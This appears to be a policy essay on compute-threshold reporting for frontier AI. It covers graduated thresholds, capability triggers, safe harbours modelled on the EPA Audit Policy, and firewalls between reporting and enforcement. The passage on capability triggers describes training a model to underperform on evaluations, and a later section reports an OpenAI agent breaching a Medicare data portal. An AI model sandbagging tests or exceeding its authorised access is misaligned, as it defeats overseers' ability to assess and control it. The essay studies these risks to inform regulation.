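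Thresholds that depend on the type of model give developers another way to avoid obligations. Pakistan taxed people at the substantially lower rates for wage earners if less than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below the halfway point and fewer just above it, evidently because some were moving income from one category to the other. President Biden's 2023 order similarly set a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could escape the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text.

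Complexity also makes the regulator's job harder. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of what counts towards the total encourages developers to design training methods that technically comply with the rule but evade its purpose. A schedule with more tiers makes more obligations depend on these definitions. It also helps companies that can afford good lawyers, as Kleven and Waseem's findings about experienced taxpayers suggest.

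The most serious safety objection is that dangerous models may face only light duties. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute only roughly predicts a model's loss, loss only roughly predicts its abilities, and its abilities only roughly predict the harm it might do. A small model that is good at biology could fall in the lowest tier. A graduated schedule would need to keep the Commission's power to classify such a model as posing systemic risk, but if the Commission used that power often, developers in the lowest tier would have more reason to fear that reporting would lead to heavier duties.

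### Moving the thresholds

Any fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many by projecting the world's total AI compute, assuming that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes according to patterns from 2017 to 2023.

| Models covered | April 2025 estimate | Median forecast | 90% range |
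|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | | 14–16 new models each year | 6–35 each year |

The forecast counts released models rather than models a particular law covers. It includes models that nobody will offer in Europe and leaves out modified versions. It also relies on a database of notable models that is less complete for smaller ones. Other estimates vary even more. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

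The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth the size of the largest run in about a year and a half. A threshold tied to the largest run would move automatically, and Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that it would keep the number of models above it manageable. But a developer would not know its duties until it knew how much compute its rivals had used. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. An exaggerated claim about one run would raise the threshold for everyone, which gives companies a reason to overstate their compute. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out this incentive.

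The alternative is for people to update the threshold. The EU AI Act tells the Commission to change it as technology develops, and Erben and colleagues suggest a review every six months. A threshold that has to last six months should allow for compute to double in that time. Because training typically takes two to six months, they also want regulators to publish the range they expect for future thresholds, so that new duties don't surprise a developer in the middle of a run. Companies can time their training around fixed review dates, so Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that can act at any time, although this makes planning harder for developers.

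They also disagree less with Heim and Koessler than the opposing pressures on the threshold might suggest. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while regulators' limited capacity and society's growing ability to cope with a given model are reasons to raise it. A single threshold has to compromise between these pressures, but a graduated schedule can address them separately. The regulator could keep the reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP and raise the testing threshold as the largest runs grow. By 2028 it might receive a short form for each of 165 models and concentrate its testing on about 15 new ones a year.

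### Triggers based on what a model can do

Compute is only a proxy for the dangerous capabilities regulators care about, so some would rather attach duties to those capabilities directly. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it shouldn't matter whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. A capability trigger would cover small models efficient enough to be dangerous and exempt large ones that are harmless. It would also go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because better algorithms would not change what it measures.

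The main reply is that developers can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only during or after training. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that forecasts of those abilities were still unreliable and that experts disagreed widely about them. A regulator that relied on capability tests alone would first hear about a model when it already existed.

Capability tests are also easier to game than compute totals. A developer could choose tests its model does badly on, or train the model to do badly on them while it remains capable elsewhere. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. If duties begin only when a developer finds something dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look hard.

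Heim and Koessler want to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. The developer could drop precautions that the tests showed to be unnecessary. Outside testers would have to run at least some of the tests, because a company that can choose its own tests can largely determine the results.

Before training is over, a regulator can learn how well a developer understands its model. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal under which developers predict their model's later test results from early ones. If the predictions are inaccurate, the regulator could add requirements. The regulator would learn how far to trust the developer's assurances, though not whether the model will turn out to be dangerous.

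If compute only determines which models are tested, a developer that expects its model to pass has less to lose by reporting honestly, but one that expects its model to fail still has a strong reason to hide the run, because reporting it leads to the test.

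## Safe harbours for those who report

A developer that has missed its reporting deadline has an extra reason to stay silent, because reporting late means admitting the violation. Many regulators respond with a safe harbour, a rule that waives or reduces the penalty for any company that reports and meets conditions published in advance.

| Arrangement | What it does | How it might apply to compute |
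|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Reduces the penalty for anyone who reports under standing conditions | A developer that reports a month late pays no fine |
| Amnesty | Forgives past violations for a limited time, usually with fewer conditions | Developers have until June to declare all their earlier runs |
| Leniency for the first confessor | Gives the largest discount to whichever participant reports first | A developer and its cloud provider hid a run together, and the first to report it pays less |
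| Small-size exemption | Removes the duty itself | A developer below a revenue limit owes no report |
| Presumption of compliance | Treats a company that follows an approved standard as obeying the law unless someone shows otherwise | A developer counts its compute by an approved method |

An exempt company files no report, so the regulator learns nothing from it. An amnesty brings in old information once, while a safe harbour can bring in reports every year. A presumption of compliance gives a company a reason to follow the standard but no reason to admit that it failed to.

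### What the protection covers

A compute safe harbour could protect a late report, an honest miscalculation or the reported run itself. If it protects only the late report or the miscalculation, it reduces the fine, but the authority can still restrict the run.

Suppose the small and large firms in the earlier euro example have both missed their deadlines and must choose between reporting late and staying silent. The table gives the average cost of each choice in millions of euros, with the other assumptions unchanged.

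| Choice | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 69.5 | 515 |
| Report late and pay the full fine | 115 | 1,600 |
| Report late with no fine | 100 | 100 |
| Report late with no fine and no restriction | 0 | 0 |

Waiving the fine persuades the large firm to report but not the small one, because most of the small firm's expected loss comes from the restriction. The authority doesn't have to waive the large firm's whole fine, since the firm would still come forward if it had to pay up to €415 million, about 28 percent of the maximum. Charging something for lateness also makes sense because otherwise a developer could wait, at no extra cost, to see whether anyone noticed the run.

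Protection for miscalculation helps a developer that is willing to file but worries that its figure may be wrong. The worry is reasonable, because honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two. But the authority can still impose any restriction that applies to the corrected figure.

Only protection for the run itself removes the fear of restriction. The authority would have to promise not to refuse or limit a run that a developer reports, which means giving up some of the power it wanted the reports for. It could make a narrower promise, such as not to refuse a run because of its size alone. In the example, that would be enough for the small firm to report if it brought the firm's chance of restriction below the 14 percent worked out earlier.

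### The terms of the Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to find and disclose their own violations. The policy is one of the better-studied safe harbours for companies. A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has one part based on the "gravity" of the violation and another that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law.

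Under the EPA's published terms, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part of the penalty. It must find the violation through regular audits or a compliance system, rather than through monitoring the law already requires. It must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days, before a regulator would probably have found it or heard about it from someone else. It must also correct the violation, usually within 60 days, prevent a repeat and cooperate with the agency.

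The remaining conditions exclude repeat violations and some others, such as those that caused serious harm or breached a court order. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75 percent cut in the gravity part of the penalty. The EPA agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions, and it doesn't routinely ask for audit reports.

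The 21-day period begins when any officer, director, employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation may have occurred. A junior employee's discovery can therefore start the period weeks before the company's lawyers hear about it.

A compute regulator could copy much of this, but not the rule that denies protection for violations a company finds through legally required monitoring. The European Commission expects providers to keep track of their compute, so a provider that found an error while doing so would lose protection because it had followed the law.

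The EPA can still collect what the company gained from the violation. This keeps the policy from making deliberate violations profitable, but it also gives companies less reason to disclose the more they gained relative to the gravity penalty. Suppose a violation has a gravity penalty of $200,000 and saved the company $50,000. If caught, the company pays $250,000. If it discloses and meets every condition, it pays at most $50,000, so disclosure makes financial sense when the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If the company instead saved $200,000 and the gravity penalty is $50,000, the chance of detection has to be above 80 percent.

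### Who disclosed, and whether they improved

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures reported by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. In fewer than a dozen cases, the agency refused to reduce a penalty because of serious harm or danger. One refusal followed a release that forced people to evacuate the surrounding area, and another followed an employee's death. Serious violations may be rare, or companies that commit them may not come forward.

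Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, favour the second explanation, suggesting that companies don't report significant violations because the policy offers them a bad deal. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, describe a more mixed set of disclosures. Many concerned paperwork, such as failing to report toxic emissions, but some facilities disclosed that they had shipped hazardous waste illegally or had not installed legally required pollution controls.

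Fear of detection seems to be a strong motive to disclose. In earlier research that Toffel and Short summarise, facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or picked them out for closer attention. The agency sometimes used this fear openly, as when it wrote to small steel mills that they had a "unique opportunity" to put things right before inspections increased. A compute regulator could send a similar letter to every company known to own enough chips for a large run.

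Forgiving violations does much less to encourage disclosure without that pressure. Several states passed laws that gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed, or let them keep their audits confidential. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed facilities and found that the laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed, as Stoner and Miller (1999) report in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact*. Stoner and Miller both worked at the EPA, which had its own disclosure policy to defend, but they did not conduct the survey.

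Toffel and Short also used Clean Air Act records to study what happened after disclosure. Regulators inspected disclosing facilities less often, especially those with good compliance records, even though the EPA had never promised this. An official told one of the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on companies that took part. Compute regulators have the same reason for restraint, because developers will stop reporting if the first ones to do so get more inspections than rivals that don't report.

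The facilities' compliance records improved as well. Fewer recorded violations could partly reflect fewer inspections, but a later version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement appeared only among facilities with clean past records. In the version published in 2011, Toffel and Short conclude that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves had earned their lighter enforcement.

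These companies chose to disclose, so they may have been planning to improve anyway. According to a research summary on the EPA's website, studies suggest that the Audit Policy does not raise compliance rates. Both findings could be true if the companies that disclosed improved but were too few to change the overall rate.

Rewarding disclosers with fewer inspections risks encouraging deliberate violations. In a model by Stafford (2008), softer future enforcement leads companies to find, fix and disclose more accidental violations, but some do this instead of avoiding deliberate ones. A developer could likewise confess to small counting errors to earn a regulator's trust and then hide a whole run. Iraq's honest declarations about its known nuclear sites similarly earned inspectors' trust.

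The regulator also has to read what companies send. The EPA now handles many routine disclosures through an automated website. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reports that in 2022 the agency's inspector general found inadequate controls for spotting signs of crime or imminent danger in these disclosures. With as few filers as BIS expected in 2024, a compute regulator could have a person read every report.

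### Foreign accounts and chip exports

From 2009 the American tax authority ran several programmes for people with undeclared foreign accounts. Participants paid back taxes, interest and a penalty, and in return they generally avoided prosecution. They still had to pay tax on the accounts in later years, which they had hidden the money to avoid, much as a developer that reports late would still face a restriction.

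Export law has a safe harbour that already covers AI chips. An exporter that finds it has sent chips to a prohibited buyer can report the violation voluntarily, and BIS treats the disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty. BIS can still refuse to license the next sale to that buyer. An exporter can accept this more easily than a developer could, because the exporter can sell its chips to someone else, while a developer that loses permission for a model may lose its whole investment.

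### When several people know

Some violations need more than one participant. For example, a cloud provider might help a developer hide a run, and each would then worry that the other would report it. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study rules that give the largest discount to the first participant to confess.

They tested such rules at Harvard on 288 students in 144 pairs. Each pair could commit a harmful act, described in neutral terms, that was worth between 200 and 1,600 tokens to each player. If both agreed to it, each had 90 seconds to decide whether to report. The fine was 900 tokens. A silent player faced a 40 percent chance of paying it if the partner also stayed silent, and a 90 percent chance if the partner reported. The second player to report always paid the full fine.

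| | No leniency | Mild leniency | Strong leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for the first to report | 900 | 420 | 300 |
| Both players reported | 0% | 58% | 79% |
| One player reported | 11% | 38% | 21% |
| Neither player reported | 89% | 4% | 0% |
| Pairs that did not commit the act, where it was worth 660 tokens or less | 38% | 31% | 31% |

With strong leniency, a player does better to report whatever the partner does. If the partner stays silent, the player loses 300 tokens by reporting and 360 on average by staying silent. If the partner reports, the player loses 600 on average by reporting, because either player may be first, and 810 by staying silent. With mild leniency, a player who trusts the partner should stay silent, which loses 360 tokens on average, while reporting loses 420. Most players didn't trust their partners that much. More than half of those who reported under either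 rule did so within about a second.

In theory the race to report should also have deterred the act, because it raised the average fine from 360 to 600 or 660 tokens, but it didn't. The small differences in the last row of the table are not statistically significant. Landeo and Spier suggest that some players overestimated their chances of being first.

People who report after the first can also get a discount. In one of their examples, three people commit an act together. A silent member has a 20 percent chance of paying the fine if nobody reports, 40 percent if one person does and 50 percent if two do. If only the first to report gets a discount and pays 20 percent of the fine, the other two stay silent, and they each pay a third of the full fine on average. If the three instead pay 20, 60 and 70 percent in the order they report, all of them report and each pays half the full fine on average.

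For compute, ordered leniency could help when a developer relies on a cloud provider or contractor that would also face a penalty. It would help little when the developer owns its data centre, unless the law also makes individual managers liable. The experiment involved strangers who played together once, while a developer and its cloud provider may do business for years and have more reason to trust each other.

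### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

Critics of leniency object that a company will break a rule more readily if it knows that confessing will reduce the penalty. The standard reply is Kaplow and Shavell's result that leniency does not weaken deterrence if the penalty for confessing equals the average penalty for staying silent. The regulator may also gain, because it learns about problems sooner, when they are cheaper to fix.

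The reply is less reassuring when detection is poor. If the authority would find only 5 percent of hidden runs, the penalty for confessing that matches the expected fine is €750,000 for a small firm under the EU's €15 million cap. The discount doesn't weaken deterrence, but deterrence was already very weak. Raising the penalty for confessing would only keep companies from coming forward, so the authority first has to get better at finding hidden runs.

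Repeated amnesties cause a different problem, because companies learn to wait for the next one. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 100 and a 30 percent chance of detection, including a 10 percent chance in the first year. The expected fine is 30, but it drops to 10 if developers expect a penalty-free amnesty after a year. A standing safe harbour avoids this as long as late reporters pay something and the terms don't keep getting better. The EPA also denies penalty relief to companies that repeat a violation at the same facility within three years.

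Finally, money can't undo some kinds of harm. In Landeo and Spier's model, the authority can deter the acts it should without spending on investigations only if the harm per participant is at most about half to two-thirds of the maximum fine. With fines capped at €15 million, that limit is at most €10 million per participant. The harm that worries AI regulators most, such as an attack with a dangerous model, could be far larger.

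The Audit Policy excludes cases of serious harm, but the same exclusion for compute could keep a developer from reporting just when the regulator most needs to know. A better rule would protect a developer from the fine if it reports a worrying model before anyone gets hurt, but not if it reports only after an attack.

### What experts have proposed for AI

The best-known proposals for AI safe harbours protect people who examine models, not companies that report on themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports a safe harbour for independent researchers. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid safety testing, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. A footnote in the report distinguishes its safe harbour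 from proposals that would protect developers.

American aviation offers a precedent for protecting people who report on themselves, giving them limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports of safety problems. But aviation reports usually concern mistakes or hazards that everyone wants to prevent, whereas a large training run may be exactly what its developer intended.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends extending protection to professional auditors as well as researchers, provided they follow established practices, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they assess, and a developer could sue an auditor whose honest findings hurt its share price. Without protection, auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

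They also want the protection to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. They oppose blanket immunity because it might leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

An auditor safe harbour could still help with compute reporting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to information about how a company allocates its compute, which could let them notice that a declared total was too low. Protection from lawsuits would make it easier for auditors to say so, but it would not help a developer that wants to correct its own report.

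### Draft terms for compute

The terms below adapt the Audit Policy to a compute threshold like the EU's. The time limits and percentages are illustrations.

| Term | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Deadline | No fine if the report arrives within 30 days after the legal deadline. After that, a quarter of the usual fine until the authority asks about the run, and no discount from then on |
| Good-faith estimate | No fine for a wrong figure if the developer recorded its method and inputs before training and updated the figure as it got real measurements |
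| Correction | The developer files the corrected total within 14 days of finding the error and starts the duties that come with it within 60 days |
| Exclusions | False records, a run split to avoid the threshold, a second late report within three years, and serious harm before the report |
| The run itself | The authority will not refuse or stop the run because of its size or the late report, but it can act on test results |

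The rule on estimates shouldn't accept every figure within a factor of two of the truth, because that would protect deliberate understatements near the threshold. The authority can use the recorded method to tell whether the developer made a mistake or deliberately sought a low number.

Suppose the small firm begins a 60-day pre-training run of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It has already used 0.5 × 10^25 to generate private training data, but it thinks only pre-training counts towards the EU threshold. On day 30, one of its lawyers reads the Commission's guidelines and realises that the data generation counts too. The total is already 0.9 × 10^25, and it will cross the threshold on day 38 and reach 1.3 × 10^25 by the end of the run.

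It isn't obvious when the firm "knew" it would cross the threshold. If it knew on day 30, its two weeks end on day 44. If it knew on day 0, because its engineers already had all the figures, the deadline passed on day 14. The draft's extra 30 days move that earlier deadline to day 44 as well, so the firm can report by then without a fine on either reading, even if its lawyers haven't settled the question.

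The rule on estimates protects the firm from penalties for the error if its records show the data generation and an honest misreading of the rules. The firm would lose that protection if an email from day 0 said that the data generation counted but that nobody would check. The firm could also lawfully stop just before day 38, but it would give up more than a third of its planned pre-training. Under the scaling law used earlier, with its exponent of −0.15, cutting pre-training from 0.8 × 10^25 to 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP would raise the model's loss by about 7 percent.

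Waiving the fine still wouldn't persuade this firm to report. It has spent half of its €200 million training budget, so a refusal would now cost it €600 million instead of €500 million. With a 20 percent chance of refusal, reporting costs €120 million on average, compared with €69.5 million for staying silent. The firm reports only if the chance of refusal falls below about 11.6 percent. The last rule in the table could lower the chance that far if most refusals would otherwise have been based on size. If the firm expects its model to fail the tests, that rule gives it little reason to report, and the authority would need the cloud provider's records to find the run.

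## Keeping reported data out of enforcement

A safe harbour changes the penalty, but the small firm still fears that its report will lead to a refusal. A firewall addresses this fear with a legal or institutional bar on using reported data for enforcement. The government keeps its powers over the run but cannot use the firm's report to exercise them.

### Four degrees of firewall

Suppose a developer reports a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on rented chips, and the authority has the power to refuse it.

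An evidence bar stops the authority from using the report itself against the developer. Officials can still read the report, ask the cloud provider for billing records and base the refusal on those. The bar delays them by little more than the time it takes to get the records.

A derived-use bar also excludes anything officials found because of the report. For example, they can't use a provider's billing records if they asked for them after reading the report, but they can if the provider sends such records every month anyway.

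A separate body, the holder, receives the reports and keeps them from the authority that issues refusals and fines. Under a totals-only rule, the holder releases only totals, such as the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP in the last quarter.

| Degree | What the enforcing authority learns from the report | What it can still do about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence bar | Everything | Follow the report up and refuse the run on other evidence |
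| Derived-use bar | Everything | Act on evidence it would have had without the report |
| Separate holder | Nothing | Act on its own sources, while the holder can warn or advise the developer |
| Totals only | How much training is going on | Plan its staffing and write general rules |

A law can combine these. A separate holder gives little protection if the enforcing authority can simply ask it for a particular company's file.

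Many firewalls bar the use of a report to impose penalties. This doesn't help a developer that reports a lawful run on time, because it faces no penalty anyway. A compute firewall would also have to bar the use of reports to impose refusals, caps and licence conditions.

Totals reveal more about individual developers when few of them file. If five developers report a total of 15 × 10^25 FLOP in one quarter and 23 × 10^25 in the next, one of them has probably added a run of 8 × 10^25, and a product launch a few months later may show which one. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Statistical offices withhold totals that rest on too few contributors. In 2024 BIS expected at most 15 filers, so a compute office following the same practice would have to withhold many of its totals.

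### What a firewall does to the company's decision

In the example in euros, the small firm lost €100 million on average by reporting and €69.5 million by staying silent.

Now suppose a derived-use bar works perfectly. Whether or not the firm reports, the authority still has a 30 percent chance of finding the run through other sources. If it does, it imposes the late restriction, which costs the firm €200 million. The expected cost of reporting is therefore 0.3 × €200 million = €60 million. This is less than €69.5 million, so the firm reports.

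In symbols, pL′ now appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out:

c + pL′ ≤ a + p(F + L′) becomes c ≤ a + pF

With a firewall, the firm weighs the cost of the paperwork against the cost of hiding plus the expected fine, so the restriction no longer affects whether it reports. This holds even for a run that officials would certainly refuse, where an honest report without a firewall would have cost the firm €500 million.

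The firm's margin is only €9.5 million, however. Each percentage point of probability that the report itself leads to an early refusal adds €4.4 million to the cost of reporting, so the firm stays silent if that probability is above about 2.2 percent.

### When registering meant confessing

American courts first dealt, in cases about gambling and guns, with reports that could be used against the people who filed them. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In the 1960s, federal law required people who took bets to register with the tax authority and pay a tax, though taking bets was a crime in almost every state. The tax authority gave the names of registered gamblers to prosecutors who asked.

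In Marchetti v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court held that a gambler who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination could not be punished for failing to register. The government suggested that the Court keep the registration duty but bar prosecutors from using the information. The Court declined because Congress had plainly intended prosecutors to have it.

Haynes v. United States, decided the same day, concerned a federal register of weapons such as machine guns and sawn-off shotguns. The duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained such a weapon illegally, so registering amounted to admitting a crime. The Court again held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence.

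Congress rewrote the firearms law later that year. The person who makes or transfers a weapon now registers it. The government cannot use the information, directly or indirectly, as evidence in a criminal case against the person who filed it if the offence happened before or at the time of filing. The only exception is for false statements. In United States v. Freed (1971), which concerned unregistered hand grenades, the Court upheld the new system. It rejected the argument that the information might still incriminate someone in a future crime, because the privilege doesn't cover crimes not yet committed. In 1974, Congress set similar limits on the use of gambling tax information.

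The firearms firewall is thus a derived-use bar, which Congress created because it would otherwise have lost the firearms register. An AI company has no such leverage, because the Supreme Court has held since Hale v. Henkel (1906) that corporations cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The firearms law itself protects only "natural persons". Since Braswell v. United States (1988), an employee who keeps company records has had to hand them over even if they incriminate that employee personally.

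Even an individual who trained a large model could hardly use the privilege against self-incrimination. It protects against criminal liability, not the refusal of a licence, and the training run is lawful. Unlike the gambling register, the duty to report the run isn't aimed at suspected criminals. In California v. Byers (1971), the Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, partly because it applied to drivers in general and was meant to regulate traffic.

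Other parts of the Constitution are unlikely to help, since Lu expects courts to accept compulsory reports of objective compute figures. European companies get a little more protection from the Orkem judgment of 1989, under which the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement. It can still demand documents and facts, including the size of a training run. A compute firewall would therefore have to come from statute, and legislators could repeal it without a court blocking them.

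### Why pilots report to NASA

American aviation shows what a firewall between reporting and enforcement can achieve when people choose to report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

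The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has aviation experts but no power over pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it releases anything, and warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

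The FAA's rules also bar it from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, such as radar, a pilot who sent NASA a report within 10 days can show the dated receipt and avoid the fine or suspension, although the violation stays on record. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached.

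NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year. It warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to file and nobody verifies most reports. Airline crews send most of them. The immunity probably skews the reports as well, since a pilot gains most from filing when a controller has already seen the mistake.

Those biases matter little for finding confusing charts and badly designed procedures, because a few good accounts are enough. But a compute regulator wants a complete list of large runs, and a voluntary system with the same biases would miss the runs the regulator cares about most. Anonymity would also fail, because perhaps only a dozen companies could have done a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas any pilot could have made one altitude error among 100,000 reports. Developers also want to finish the runs they report, unlike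 pilots, who report mistakes they want to stop making.

### Firewalls for cyber incidents

Cyber incident laws are a closer parallel to compute reporting because they apply to companies and some of the reports are compulsory. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires larger businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. Government bodies may use the report to respond to the attack and help others, but generally not to investigate or punish the business for breaking other laws. Criminal investigations are an exception, but the report is generally inadmissible against the business at trial. Similar limits apply to what companies voluntarily tell the national cyber security coordinator about a serious incident.

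Australians call this "limited use", and the government has stressed that it isn't a safe harbour. The privacy regulator can still fine the company if it learns of a breach from customers or demands the same facts under its own powers.

The American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, requires operators of essential services to report serious incidents to the federal cyber security agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the detailed rules in 2024. Federal, state and local governments cannot regulate or punish a company using information they obtained solely through its report, but they can use that information to develop general rules on cyber security. Documents that a company wrote only to report are also inadmissible in court, though its ordinary records can still be admitted.

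The American law withdraws this protection from companies that do not report. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can request information and then issue a subpoena, and it may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. A compute law could easily copy this by having the firewall cover developers that file on time but not those that wait for the authority to ask.

### Australia's plan for frontier AI

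Australia is deciding whether to extend limited use to AI companies. An OpenAI agent breached a government Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November ministers announced mandatory safety rules for frontier AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents, with a new regulator and "significant penalties".

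Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the announcement did not mention protections for companies that report. However, the government's review of the breach, which published its recommendations the same day, proposed exploring protections similar to limited use for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted that recommendation, so the bill may still include protections.

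Some of the review's other recommendations could make companies less candid. The review asked agencies to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. An incident report would often provide much of the evidence for prosecuting that offence.

A parliamentary committee has gone further than the ministers. In October it recommended limits on the use of information that companies voluntarily disclose about unauthorised activity. The protection proposed in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarised on 2 December, would cover information that companies must give certain authorities. Regulators could not use this information to apply penalties, but they could investigate independently and penalise any breaches they found. None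 of this is law, and the November announcement came without a draft bill.

The committee's version would still leave a large gap for compute reporting. It covers penalties for unauthorised activity but not refusals. The government has not yet decided whether a compute threshold will determine which companies are covered. If a threshold is used, the compute total that brings a company under the rules would be unprotected unless the drafters add protection for it.

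The committee also wants evaluators embedded in AI companies with "employee-like access", so they could see training runs directly. If they are allowed to tell the regulator what they see, the firewall around the company's report will matter much less.

### A run that officials believe is dangerous

Suppose the small firm reports a 60-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the law, as under the BIS proposal of 2024, it must report test results as well as compute. The results show that the half-trained model already gives testers useful help with making a deadly virus. Officials who read the report believe the run should stop.

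With only an evidence bar, the enforcing authority can stop the firm within days by demanding the same test results under its ordinary powers. Under a derived-use bar, the authority knows about the danger but cannot act on it. If a separate body holds the report, its staff can call the firm, offer help with security and urge it to pause, but the firm can decline. Under a totals-only rule, the authority sees the quarterly total rise by 3 × 10^26 but learns nothing about viruses.

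The purpose of compute reports seems to be a decisive argument against strong firewalls, because governments collect the reports so that they can act before a dangerous model exists. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats the lack of a power to stop unsafe development as one of the country's main gaps. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training. That power would be of little use if the regulator could not act on the reports it received.

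The committee would keep the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests models and currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. This separation could become a firewall if the institute held the reported data. But the committee's reason for the separation is to put enforcement powers alongside the institute's expertise, and unless a law restricts what the institute can pass on, companies have to assume it will share what it learns with the regulator.

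The argument against firewalls depends on the assumption that firms would report without one. Suppose ten firms like the small one each have a run that officials would certainly refuse. With no firewall, reporting costs each firm €500 million and staying silent costs it €69.5 million, so none of them reports, and the authority finds about three of the runs, late. With a perfect firewall, all ten report. The authority still finds about three runs on its own, so it loses no refusals, and a government office knows about the other seven. The office can warn those seven developers and help hospitals and security agencies prepare.

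Ten large firms with the same stakes, by contrast, would report even a run that officials were certain to refuse, because silence would cost each of them €515 million. The authority could then stop all ten runs. With a firewall, it could stop only about three, without gaining any reports. If the large firms' losses were ten times higher, they would hide the runs, because reporting would cost each of them €5 billion and silence only about €1.1 billion.

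Whether a firewall defeats the purpose of reporting depends mostly on how the fine for not reporting compares with the value of the model. If the fine is large enough to make companies file even damaging reports, a firewall stops the authority from acting on reports it would have received anyway. If the fine is smaller, the authority wouldn't have received those reports without a firewall. A government could offer the firewall only to companies below a certain turnover, but that would be hard to defend in public because it would protect the dangerous runs of small companies and expose those of large ones.

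Public opinion is a problem for any strict firewall. If someone used a reported model in an attack, an inquiry would find that a government office had held the model's test results for months. Legislators would probably abolish the firewall within weeks, perhaps even for reports that companies had already filed. Developers can foresee this, so a promise never to act on reported data may be less believable than a firewall with a narrow exception written in advance.

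### What each exception costs

Every exception reduces the small firm's €9.5 million margin. An exception for false reports reduces it least, because an honest firm has little to fear from it if the law protects good-faith estimates. The firearms register has had such an exception since 1968. But prosecuting a false compute figure would reveal the run to the enforcing authority, so the law would have to bar the authority from using the case to refuse the run.

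An exception for dangerous runs would discourage reporting much more. The firm with the virus results would expect officials to use it, and would not report if it put the chance of refusal above 2.2 percent. An exception for every run that officials found worrying would therefore deter most of the reports it was meant to cover. A narrower one might require a judge or an independent panel to agree that serious harm was likely to occur before the authority could find the run on its own. Few companies expect their model to be that dangerous, so most would still report, but the few that do would not report.

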